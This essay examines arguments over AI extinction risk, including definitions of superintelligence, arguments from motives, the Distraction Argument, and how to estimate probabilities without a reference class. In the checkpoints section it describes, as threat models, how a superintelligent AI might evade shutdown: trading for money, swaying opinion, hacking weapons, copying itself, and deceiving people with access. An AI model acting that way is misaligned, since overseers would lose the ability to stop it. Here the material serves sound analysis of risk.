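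In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in a Nature comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that it does. They wrote that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every subject or a mind that works like a human one. People are generally intelligent, though no person is perfect or knows everything. They concluded that current language models are also generally intelligent by reasonable standards, including Turing's.

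They are right that perfection cannot be a standard for human-level intelligence, since no human meets it. A critic who replies that the models only approximate patterns in text is redescribing them, and still has to say what such a system could not do. A stronger reply is that the models lack an ability nearly everyone has, such as learning a job over several months and remembering it.

*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025, quantifies that reply. They define AGI as an AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Using a theory from the psychology of human intelligence, they divide general intelligence into ten equally weighted broad abilities, such as reasoning, memory and perception. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The models did well on tasks that depended on knowledge, but had almost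 no ability to store new long-term memories. Those models are now old, so the scores are more useful for understanding the method than for judging current AI.

Chen's group and Hendrycks's group could agree on everything the models can do and still disagree about whether the models are generally intelligent. The better definition depends on what someone wants to conclude. People with severe amnesia can think even though they cannot form lasting memories, so a machine without lasting memory could still be enough to show that machines can think. But memory matters to an employer who wants to replace a worker, because an employee who forgot everything each evening would be of little use in many jobs. The total score can mislead this employer, because a system with full marks in nine abilities and none in memory would score 90%.

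Hendrycks's co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, who warns of catastrophe from AI, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models. They expect different things from AI, but they agreed on one measure before they knew how later models would score. If one of them later rejects the measure because of an unwelcome score, the others can ask what was wrong with it in 2025.

### Superior by definition

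Pessimists sometimes defend their case by appealing to the meaning of "superintelligence". One example is Swoboda and colleagues' reply to the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. They list five checkpoints at which people could stop a dangerous AI. People can decide not to build it or, once it exists, keep control of the resources it needs, refrain from automating the whole economy, keep it away from weapons of mass destruction, or shut it down. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice that an AI was trying to wipe them out, and then turn off the computers. Other defenders of the argument say that an AI would protect people while it needed them to supply its energy and chips, just as people need the plants that produce oxygen.

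Swoboda and colleagues think that anyone who relies on the four later checkpoints underestimates a superintelligence. They cite Bostrom's definition, by which a superintelligence outperforms humans in many areas, including planning and persuasion, so they expect it to get past each checkpoint. It could earn money by trading in financial markets, sway public opinion, hack into weapons systems, and place copies of itself in many locations before anyone tried to switch it off.

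The definition makes a superintelligence much better than people at planning, but this supports the claim that it could avoid being shut down less than it seems to. Being better at a task doesn't guarantee success from every starting position. A chess grandmaster is far better than an average club player, but would expect to lose to one after giving up a queen and both rooks. Whether a superintelligence could avoid being shut down would depend on what it controlled at the start and how hard the task was, as well as its intelligence.

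A pessimist could remove the difficulty by using "superintelligence" only for systems that can evade every human check. "No check will stop a superintelligence" would then be true by definition, as Euler's formula is under Alpha's joke definition. But the pessimist also claims that people are likely to build a superintelligence, and the new definition would make that claim much harder to support. Rising test scores are some evidence that AI will surpass people in most fields, but weaker evidence that it will be able to evade every human check.

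Swoboda and colleagues do not go that far. They name specific methods, which critics can examine one at a time. For instance, an optimist can ask how an AI would hack a weapon that isn't connected to any network, and a pessimist can answer that it might persuade or deceive someone who has access. Neither needs the definition to make their argument. The definition also does not help with the checkpoint before the system exists, which Swoboda and colleagues consider the most promising one. There they rely on evidence that new abilities have appeared in AI models without warning, that the methods for looking inside models can give plausible but misleading results, and that competition gives companies a reason to play down the danger.

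The word "superintelligent" can also be defined in a way that reassures people. Swoboda and colleagues quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who does not believe that a superintelligent system would disregard human values, such as the view that killing everyone is wrong. As a prediction about such systems, this is debatable. But if caring about people were part of the meaning of "superintelligent", the pessimist could drop the word and worry instead about a system that plans and persuades better than anyone but does not care about people.

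In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accuse pessimists of using "intelligence" in two senses. Pessimists say that AI may become so intelligent that people lose control of it, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon think the first claim is about general intelligence, which would include the ability to reflect on one's goals, while the second holds only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goals one has. If they are right, the two claims do not combine into an argument. A pessimist can answer by using the instrumental sense in both claims, on the grounds that skill at achieving goals is enough to take power. This removes the ambiguity, but the pessimist then has to defend the claim that a system which never questioned its goals could still outwit people who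 question theirs.

### When every disaster is human frailty

Swoboda and colleagues find the opposite fault in the Argument from Human Frailty, their name for one reply to pessimists. According to this argument, AI can threaten humanity only through human failings, such as recklessness, ignorance or malice. Reducing those failings would therefore reduce the danger, and it is worth doing anyway. Its conclusion is that there is little need to spend much on studying how a superintelligence might take over.

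Swoboda and colleagues offer a possible counterexample. Several groups of researchers work independently, and none is careless, but their results are dangerous in combination. A defender can say that failing to work together, or combining results without thinking about the risks, is itself a human frailty. Swoboda and colleagues see some merit in this reply. But anyone who always answers this way will end up attributing every harm from technology to frailty, provided they trace the decisions back far enough. The claim that preventing a disaster means reducing the relevant frailty then becomes trivially true.

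The new meaning also undermines the conclusion. If "frailty" includes failing to foresee how an AI might take over, people who want to reduce frailty may have to study takeovers, which the argument was supposed to make unnecessary. A defender could instead name the failings in advance and claim, for example, that better security and stricter laws would prevent most deliberate misuse of AI. This claim is substantive and may well be true, but it concerns only misuse, so it gives no reason to neglect the danger from a system that pursues its own goals.

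### Checking a changed definition

When someone answers an objection by explaining what a word means, it helps to know whether they gave it that meaning before or after the objection. People can't design a definition to avoid a counterexample they haven't heard. Bostrom published his definition of superintelligence in 2014, so he did not invent it to answer Schmidt. A later change is more suspicious, but it can still be legitimate. The teacher also revises his claim only after seeing the picture frame, but unlike Delta, he admits that the original claim was false. Earlier in the dialogue, when someone finds a fault in another step of his proof, he says that honesty prevents him from making hidden changes with sentences that begin "I meant".

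A late change also needs a reason other than saving the claim. One sign of such a reason is that people can tell whether a case fits the new meaning without first knowing whether it would refute the claim. They can do this with "will stretch flat", but not with "whatever machines haven't done yet". Another sign is that the change leads to new predictions, some of which come true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), Lakatos's later work on science held that scientists could reasonably protect a theory from contrary evidence if their revisions met this standard. The token explanation of the "strawberry" mistake can meet it, but "everyone has off days" can't, because it predicts nothing. If tokens are the problem, a model should count better when someone puts spaces between the letters, and should make similar mistakes with other words that it receives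 in large pieces.

Redefining a word may be reasonable and still fail to save the argument. One can check by substituting the new meaning wherever the word occurs. For example, someone might argue that a language model doesn't really want anything, so it will not resist being switched off. If "want" means having goals that guide behaviour, the premise gives the conclusion some support but needs evidence about how the model behaves. When shown a model that pursues a goal through many steps, the speaker might reply that real wanting involves feeling. This makes the premise easier to defend, but the conclusion no longer follows, because a chess program moves its queen out of danger without feeling anything.

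## Do the motives or the effects of an argument count against it?

Some critics object to someone making a claim, rather than to the claim itself. They say that the speaker stands to gain from it, or that talking about it does harm. For example, critics say that warnings of extinction bring money and influence to the people who give them, and that they distract people from the harm AI already does.

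### Ezekiel Bulver and the bank balance

In 1941 the writer C. S. Lewis coined the word "Bulverism" for assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining how he became so silly. He named it after an imaginary boy, Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answered, "Oh you say that because you are a man", and Bulver concluded that nobody needs to refute anything.

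Lewis imagined doing his accounts and finding a large bank balance. Someone who suspected wishful thinking would have to check the sums, because studying his psychology could not settle the matter. If the sums were wrong, the wish might explain the mistake. Lewis also noticed that both sides of a dispute can accuse each other of wishful thinking. In his day people rejected capitalists' economics because capitalists wanted capitalism, and communists' economics for the same sort of reason. If hidden wishes discredited all beliefs, they would also discredit the belief that they do so.

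Bulverism is a form of the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim true or false solely by where it came from. Suber criticizes the same habit in people who use a theory to explain why its critics disagree instead of answering their objections.

But in Lewis's example the figures can be checked. Suppose he had lost them, wanted a loan, and told a lender he was rich. The lender would have only his word, so his reason to exaggerate would matter.

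### How much a motive takes away

A likelihood ratio shows how much a speaker's motive matters. The ratio is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose an independent tester calls a model safe 90% of the time when it is safe and 10% of the time when it isn't. A "safe" verdict from this tester has a ratio of 9, so a listener who started at even odds should now be 90% sure that the model is safe. Suppose a second tester gets a bonus if the model is released, and says "safe" 95% of the time when it is and 60% of the time when it isn't. This tester's verdict has a ratio of about 1.6, so a listener who started at even odds should be only 61% sure.

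With a large enough bonus, the second tester might say "safe" whatever the results. The ratio would then be 1, and the listener should stay at 50% rather than go lower, because a tester who always says "safe" gives no evidence either way. So a motive can make someone's testimony worthless as evidence without making it evidence for the opposite.

A motive also does little to weaken a statement that goes against the speaker's interest. The tester with the bonus says "unsafe" 40% of the time when the model is unsafe and 5% of the time when it is safe. That is a ratio of 8, so the statement is almost as strong evidence as it would be from the independent tester, whose ratio is 9.

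Suppose the tester with the bonus reports that the model refused all 500 dangerous requests in a public collection. A listener who runs the same requests and gets the same result no longer has to trust the tester about it. But the bonus may have influenced which result the tester chose to report. If the tester tried ten collections and mentioned only the best one, the report is true but is poor evidence of safety. So when listeners can check a premise, the speaker's motive gives them no reason to doubt it, but they still have reason to ask what the speaker left out.

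### Baptists, bootleggers and doomers

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a well-known argument from motives in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). He borrowed an idea that economists had drawn from the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they believed drink was ruining society, while bootleggers grew rich by selling it illegally. In the AI debate, his Baptists are people who sincerely fear catastrophe, and his bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source competitors. Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win. After the 2008 financial crisis, he writes, reformers wanted to break up the largest banks, but the law Congress passed left those banks larger than before.

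This is a reasonable argument about regulation, and anyone can test it against a particular bill by asking what compliance would cost and which companies could afford it. It has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, and Andreessen accepts that the Baptists may be right even when bootleggers are using them. He also writes that attacking people's motives is not enough and that their arguments should be considered on their merits.

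Andreessen then addresses the merits of the pessimist's case. He argues that AI has no goals and will not want to kill anyone, because it isn't alive. But a chess program pursues a goal without being alive. He soon returns to motives, suggesting that people who build AI and also warn about it are claiming credit for the importance of their work, that professional safety researchers are "paid to be doomers", and that the movement resembles a Californian cult. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten* criticizes him for psychoanalysing people who raise concerns instead of addressing the issue. Point Nine is itself a venture capital firm, so investing in technology evidently doesn't commit a person to Andreessen's view.

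A salary is a reason to give some of what safety researchers say less weight. If one of them says, "I have studied this for decades and I am terrified", listeners have to take the fear on trust, and a researcher whose grants depend on the danger has a reason to overstate it. How much to discount such a claim depends on whether the researcher would have said the same thing if the danger were slight. Many people feared AI before anyone paid them to study it, so the salary explains little of their fear. One of Andreessen's examples of people paid to attack AI is a link to a Stanford report. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs followed the link and noted that the researchers had found many benefits as well as some causes for concern, which one would not expect from people paid to spread panic.

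Pessimists in turn accuse optimists of having a financial interest in staying calm. Yampolskiy's list of sceptics, for example, includes people with a conflict of interest. Andreessen is an obvious target, since AI is central to many of the start-ups he invests in, as Fortune's *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’* (2023) pointed out. The technology blog Disconnect added that his firm had been one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency. These facts are reasons to give less weight to his forecasts, such as his promise that every child will have an infinitely patient AI tutor, but they don't affect whether his argument that AI has no goals is sound.

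A listener who discounts researchers' warnings about AI because the researchers are paid should also discount investors' reassurances, since investors have money at stake too. That leaves the arguments that can be judged without trusting the person making them.

### Does fear of extinction sell AI?

Some critics think AI companies profit from alarm. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this case in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decision-making. In December 1953, the heads of American cigarette companies met to discuss evidence that smoking was harmful and decided to call for more research. Other industries copied them. AI executives instead draw attention to what their products might do one day. In March 2023 some of them, including Elon Musk, called for a moratorium on new language models,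 but none observed it. At the time, politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. Kayser-Bril argues that talk of future danger made present harms look small and the companies look like the only people able to control their creations. In September 2023 the President of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated a warning about extinction and praised the industry's voluntary rules. Some months later she pushed to weaken the AI Act.

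If executives would warn of extinction whether or not the danger was real, their warnings are no evidence either way and everyone should ignore them. The evidence that they would do so is mixed. Ignoring the moratorium fits a cynical strategy, but it also fits sincere fear combined with an unwillingness to stop while competitors carry on. The history of other industries doesn't support Kayser-Bril's argument either. By his own account the AI companies' strategy is new, and even the nuclear industry always played down its dangers. Swoboda and colleagues think the strategy would be risky for a company, because frightened politicians are likely to regulate more.

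Even if Kayser-Bril is right about the executives, his argument doesn't cover people with nothing to sell. Bostrom published his book on superintelligence in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so it cannot have begun as their lobbying. Kayser-Bril suggests only that the companies saw the power of an existing story and used it. He also criticizes the argument itself, saying that their warnings owe more to *Terminator* and *The Matrix* than to facts, but he doesn't support this claim.

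Andreessen and Kayser-Bril both think that fear of AI benefits large companies, but Andreessen expects it to produce rules that keep out competitors, while Kayser-Bril thinks it has helped the companies escape rules. People can investigate this disagreement by looking at which laws passed, who lobbied for them and who gained, without deciding whether AI could cause extinction.

### The ideologies behind AGI

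In their 2024 paper on the "TESCREAL bundle", AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and philosopher Émile Torres argue that much of the motivation to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) comes from a set of values rooted in the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. They write that the eugenicists' prejudices remain common among people trying to build AGI. In their view, the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while the builders use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability.

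People still use the argument. In *Whose Safety?*, Ahmed et al. (2026) repeat it and add that the bundle relies on eugenicist ideas about IQ and that its promise to save humanity leaves out Black people and other marginalised groups.

The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* accuses Torres of the genetic fallacy, arguing that having a eugenicist great-great-grandfather does not make someone a eugenicist, and that two movements do not share their faults merely because some people belong to both. This is a good answer to anyone who infers from the history that AI is harmless. But *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's institute DAIR, presents Gebru and Torres's paper as an answer to the question of what motivates people to build AGI. The origins of an idea are plainly relevant to that question, and historians can judge whether Gebru and Torres have traced them correctly.

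The history can also suggest which assumptions to examine. If a warning about superintelligence relies on a single scale of intelligence that eugenicists helped to popularise, there is reason to ask whether the scale makes sense. The answer depends on what is known about intelligence, and Kevin Kelly raised the same doubt without mentioning eugenics. Likewise, anyone can check whether a safety programme neglects harm to Black people without knowing which philosophy its founders prefer.

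Gebru and Torres end with advice that doesn't depend on history and that many pessimists would agree with. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, because people can develop safety procedures for those but not for a machine that is supposed to know everything.

### The Distraction Argument

Kayser-Bril's article combines a claim about motives with one about effects, that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. The journal *Nature* took a similar position in a 2023 editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Swoboda and colleagues collected several versions from the press and reconstructed them as one argument with two premises:

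1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects: (a) more hype and investment; (b) technology executives who dominate the policy debate and call for self-regulation; (c) companies that steer public discussion towards future risks; (d) politicians who concentrate on laws for future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harm AI does today.

One argument concludes that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. For each supposed effect of such talk, the questions asked were whether it occurs, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would be a distraction.

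| Effect | Does it occur, and why? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Investment | Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily, since money can go to both problems |
| (b) Executives | They are prominent, probably because they already had power and money | It could, but companies in most industries resist regulation |
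| (c) Companies' framing | Little evidence; Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline | Somewhat, if companies also play down present harms |
| (d) Legislation | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk | In principle |

On premise 2, they answer that the amount of attention is not always fixed, and that worrying about extinction may lead people to consider many kinds of harm. They allow that some trade-offs may exist. For instance, removing bias from training data might be a priority for someone concerned with present harms but useless to someone concerned with extinction. They conclude that the Distraction Argument is "largely unsupported".

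Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause. Readers can look up what the governor signed and vetoed, so Uuk's employer matters only as a reason to look for laws that the paper omits, though a critic might say that he would reject the argument anyway. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who think that speculation about extinction harms regulation, give some other examples: von der Leyen's speech, the appointment of Yoshua Bengio to help lead work on a European code of practice for AI, and the bill that the governor vetoed, which a group worried about extinction had helped to draft. These examples show that the warnings reached people in power, but not that those people neglected something else as a result.

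The evidence on the other side has a similar gap. Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on Grunewald's *Attention on Existential Risk from AI Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (2023), which found that public interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown as worry about extinction rose. But if a newspaper publishes 10 articles about biased AI one year and 20 the next, along with 30 about extinction, its coverage of bias has doubled but might have tripled without the extinction stories. To test whether one subject crowds out another, researchers need to compare people who heard about extinction with similar people who did not.

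### What five headlines did to public opinion

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, made that comparison. They surveyed 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom, in three online experiments between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short introduction. Other groups read about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the writing style would be consistent across groups.

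In Study 1, the participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm. In Study 2, new participants rated how likely each harm was within ten years and how great its impact would be. In Study 3, another 4,800 people gave all three ratings. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average rating.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 or 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
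| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 (n.s.) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (n.s.) | +0.07 (n.s.) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) |

Here "n.s." marks changes that were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses. The correction was needed because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests some results will look significant by chance.

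The fall of 0.42 is the only sign of distraction in the table. It narrowly missed statistical significance, with a corrected P value of 0.051 against the usual threshold of 0.05. But the larger Study 3 found a slight rise, which suggests that the fall was due to chance. Participants in that study also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read.

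This is good evidence against the simplest version of the Distraction Argument, in which people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias and lost jobs. It doesn't test whether months of such coverage would have the same effect as five headlines. A more serious limit is that the ratings don't require a trade-off. A participant can give both kinds of harm a nine out of ten, but a legislature that spends a day on one bill can't spend that day on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the effect on institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention as an open question.

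A study of legislators would have to count something scarce, such as hearings or staff time, and compare similar committees that heard a lot or a little about extinction. Until someone does this, neither side can say much about distraction in parliaments. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, by a writer who fears extinction, goes too far in concluding from the experiments that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes said more cautiously, in a University of Zurich press release, that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

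### Present harms as a rounding error

Some people who worry about extinction make the opposite mistake and dismiss present harms as small by comparison. *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan's reply to Gebru and Torres, reports Torres's criticism of Nick Bostrom for holding that a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction can outweigh certain deaths now. For example, suppose that 10 quadrillion people could live in the future if humanity survives. Reducing the chance of extinction by one in 100 million would then save 100 million lives on average, more than almost any project that helps people today.

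Suppose someone objects that a company's hiring software rejects qualified women. Replying that this is nothing beside extinction doesn't deny the charge or excuse the company, which can correct its software whatever the risk of extinction. Multiplying a small reduction in that risk by the number of possible future people might be relevant to a donor deciding where to send a million dollars. Even then, the donor would need to know how much the donation would change, not how large the whole problem is. Nobody knows whether a given safety project lowers the risk by one in 100 million, leaves it unchanged, or raises it. The donor would also have to accept that preventing the loss of possible future people matters as much as saving living ones, which many people deny.

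The comparison also treats the two problems as separate. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the damage AI already does to politics and society may make other existential risks worse. For example, if AI-generated misinformation weakened governments' response to an engineered epidemic, reducing misinformation would help prevent extinction. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a response to the *Nature* editorial, asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

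### If the distraction were real

Suppose a careful study found that each hour legislators spent on extinction took an hour away from deepfakes. That would be a reason to discuss extinction less if the hour on deepfakes would have done more good. To judge that, people would have to estimate how great the danger of extinction is, which is the question the Distraction Argument was supposed to let them set aside.

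Arguments from effects are useful for deciding what to say. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) want more public involvement in the governance of AI, and argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting pressure for it. They report that concern rises more when people hear about nearer harms, such as job loss or damage to mental health. A campaigner could accept this and change their leaflets while remaining certain that AI threatens extinction.

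The *Nature* editorial suggests that talk of all-powerful machines also encourages countries to race to build them. Ahmed et al. similarly argue that fear of catastrophe has led some people to try to build superintelligence first. If so, pessimists have a strong reason to change how they give their warnings, but no reason to think the danger is smaller, because a race would leave less time for safety work and make a catastrophe more likely.

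## Who must prove what when nobody knows the odds?

Motives and effects don't show how likely AI is to cause human extinction, and people who estimate the likelihood directly get very different answers. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) put the chance at about 50%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of it happening within a decade above 10%. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) reported Hubinger's figure but was more afraid of what people would do to each other with AI.

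When nobody can establish the odds, people argue about what to assume. One side says everyone should treat AI as safe because nobody has proved it dangerous, and the other says everyone should treat it as dangerous because nobody has proved it safe. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, called this "null hypothesis football". A null hypothesis is an assumption that stands until someone produces evidence against it, and each side wants its own assumption to have that status.

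### The plunge and the starship

The economist Tyler Cowen argued in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, March 2023) that nobody can foresee where AI will lead, just as nobody foresaw what the printing press would do. He recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely, including extinction. He also suspected that long arguments about the future make people gloomier, because it is easier to describe how everything could be destroyed than how a changed world would hold together. He concluded that "we should take the plunge".

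Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, published on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander imagined astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, but few people would find that reassuring.

Alexander then looked for a better argument that Cowen might have meant, and considered three. The first, that few things have ever threatened humanity, depends on choosing a favourable reference class. The second was that extinction has a 1% chance because it is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, but the outcomes need not be equally likely, and anyone could lower the figure by inventing more of them. The third was that people should assign no probability to a danger until someone proves it. Alexander compared this to doctors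 saying early in the COVID-19 pandemic that there was no evidence of the virus spreading between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33% and challenged Cowen to give a number. He added that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it 50%. That rule works for a single meaningless sentence, but not in general. If "AI will kill everyone", "AI will enslave everyone" and "AI will make everyone free and rich" each got 50%, their probabilities would add up to 150%, which is impossible because the outcomes exclude each other. Total ignorance is therefore no basis for assigning a probability to either doom or safety.

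Alexander's quotations also leave out the strongest part of Cowen's case. Cowen had anticipated the question of whether anyone would board a plane with radical uncertainty about its landing, and he answered that staying on the ground is impossible. He thought Americans' unusual period of physical safety and slow technological change was ending whatever they did about AI. If every option is uncertain, he argued, uncertainty gives no reason to prefer slowing down, and people may as well choose the option with large benefits, which might include help against other existential risks. Cowen is not treating uncertainty as evidence of safety here. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270*, the two men exchanged further replies, partly about whether Alexander had misunderstood the post.

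Even on this reading, the uncertainty about the two options may not be equal. A family fleeing a flood may know little about either of two roads, but if engineers doubt the bridge on one of them, the family should take the other. Cowen therefore needs a reason to think slower development would be no safer. He argues that international cooperation is unavailable and that waiting might let China take the lead. This is a reasonable argument, but it relies on a fairly confident political forecast, which fits poorly with the radical agnosticism he recommends.

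Cowen's suspicion about long arguments has some independent support. On the Effective Altruism Forum, bgarfinkel observed that people who study existential risks worry most about the risks that are hardest to analyse. Someone who first hears of such a risk might reasonably give it a 10% chance. If the truth later became clear, there would be a 90% chance that the worry had been unfounded, so risks that people can analyse tend to drop down the list, leaving the others near the top. This may explain why AI ranks so high, but it doesn't show that the initial 10% was too high.

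Pessimists also draw conclusions from ignorance. In the discussion of *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, one pessimist described AI development as a series of steps of unknown size towards a runaway process, and could not see why the chance of surviving should exceed 90%. Someone replied, "You only appeal to uncertainty." Failing to see why the chance should be above 90% is not a reason to think it is below 90%.

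### Show us the model

In April 2023, Tyler Cowen asked on Marginal Revolution for a refereed paper with a formal model showing that the risk is high. If the chance of catastrophe were 99%, 80% or even 30%, he wrote, someone should be able to model the basic mechanics. He had looked at several papers and thought none came close. *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* records him saying on the podcast EconTalk that people worried about COVID-19 or climate change can offer models that others test against data.

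Richard Ngo, who then worked on governance at OpenAI, agreed that safety researchers had not tried hard enough to set out their arguments in formal papers, but doubted that a formal model would reveal much. His own paper aimed to show that AI seeking power against its makers' wishes is a credible hypothesis. He thought that most people who accepted this would want to investigate further, whether they put the chance at 10% or 90%.

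The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had already written a model of sorts, in which a catastrophe happens only if several things all go wrong. Cowen had dismissed it, among other papers. New Savanna's *Can we make sense of AI Doom?* (2023) mentions a similar attempt by Rohit Krishnan, based on the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying a series of factors. The results of such models depend heavily on the probabilities people choose. Six steps with an 80% chance each give an overall chance of 26%, but at 50% each the overall chance is 1.6%.

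A model can help by making people state their assumptions. One forum user built a simple model in which alignment improves at first, then collapses once AI becomes better at deceiving people than they are at overseeing it. The user and Cowen agreed that this model was not real evidence. An epidemic model is more useful because researchers can measure how fast a disease spreads and correct the model within weeks. Economists have since taken up the subject. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, discussed in the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner analyse scenarios of extinction and economic growth.

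Cowen asked what a young person should infer from the lack of peer-reviewed models, though he conceded that it did not make the claims wrong. The lack is some evidence against the claims if a real danger would probably have led people to publish such models. But Ngo's admission suggests another explanation, that worried people wrote mostly for each other.

By August 2026 Cowen had a different test. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he told people worried about AI to buy put options, which give their owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price and so pay off in a crash. He suspected that people who would not spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on them did not, deep down, believe their own warnings. The writer Tom Chivers had explained that he expected AI to boost the economy, with a smaller chance that it would kill everyone, in which case nobody could spend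 the winnings. Cowen answered that in many bad scenarios markets would crash well before the end. His challenge is fair to someone who predicts years of visible disasters, but not to someone who expects a sudden takeover after a boom. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) added that the investment advice he had received from people worried about AI was mostly optimistic, such as to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and had paid off well.

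### Where could a probability come from?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, and that all three fail for AI extinction. Their claim that extinction by AI has no reference class is part of this argument.

An inductive estimate uses past cases, as when an insurer works out a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Nobody can make such an estimate for extinction caused by AI, because there is no reference class of similar past cases.

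A deductive estimate uses a reliable theory. Astronomers have seen many small asteroids hit the Earth and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. People have tried something similar for AI by assuming that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this assumption is far less reliable than the asteroid theory, and that it concerns when such AI will arrive, not whether people will lose control of it.

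That leaves estimates based on the forecaster's judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) spend months trying to persuade each other. The experts' median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, though a quarter gave at least 12% and another quarter at most 0.25%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and few people in either group changed their minds.

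Narayanan and Kapoor argue against simply trusting whoever has the better forecasting record, because an overall score hides exaggeration about rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows and reports the true probability, and another who also knows it but never reports less than 1%. The first would need about 100 million forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring higher under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another.

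A few hundred forecasts can be enough to detect large exaggerations about rare events in general. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens. If 1% had been right each time, the chance of that result would be only about 5%, so it is evidence of exaggeration. But someone who forecasts rare storms well may know nothing about AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger argument when they say that no forecaster has a relevant record.

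They also list reasons why forecasters may overestimate the risk, for instance because people who already fear AI are more likely to join the groups that make these forecasts. But they set aside reasons for underestimates, arguing that people who want to restrict others' freedom must justify their figures. That may be a good rule for legislators, but it's a bad way to find out how large the risk is, because correcting only for overestimates biases the answer downwards.

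Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development, and add that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. When a reader asked how they could know that if nobody can forecast the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor promised to argue for it in a later essay. Their claim needs the same kind of support as a pessimist's claim that restrictions would reduce the risk.

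### Deciding without a number

Refusing to state a probability does not postpone the decision. Suppose a precaution costs C and would certainly prevent a loss L, which otherwise has probability *p*. Going without the precaution costs *p* × L on average, so the precaution is worth buying when *p* × L is greater than C, or

*p* > C / L

For example, if a $200 alarm would prevent a $100,000 fire, it is worth buying when the chance of fire is above 0.2%. A householder who doesn't buy the alarm because nobody can know the odds makes the same choice as one who thinks the chance is below 0.2%. If the reason is that alarms are noisy, the noise should be counted in C. The same reply applies to Cowen's "distant possibility", since going ahead with AI makes sense only if the chance of extinction is low enough for the benefits to outweigh it.

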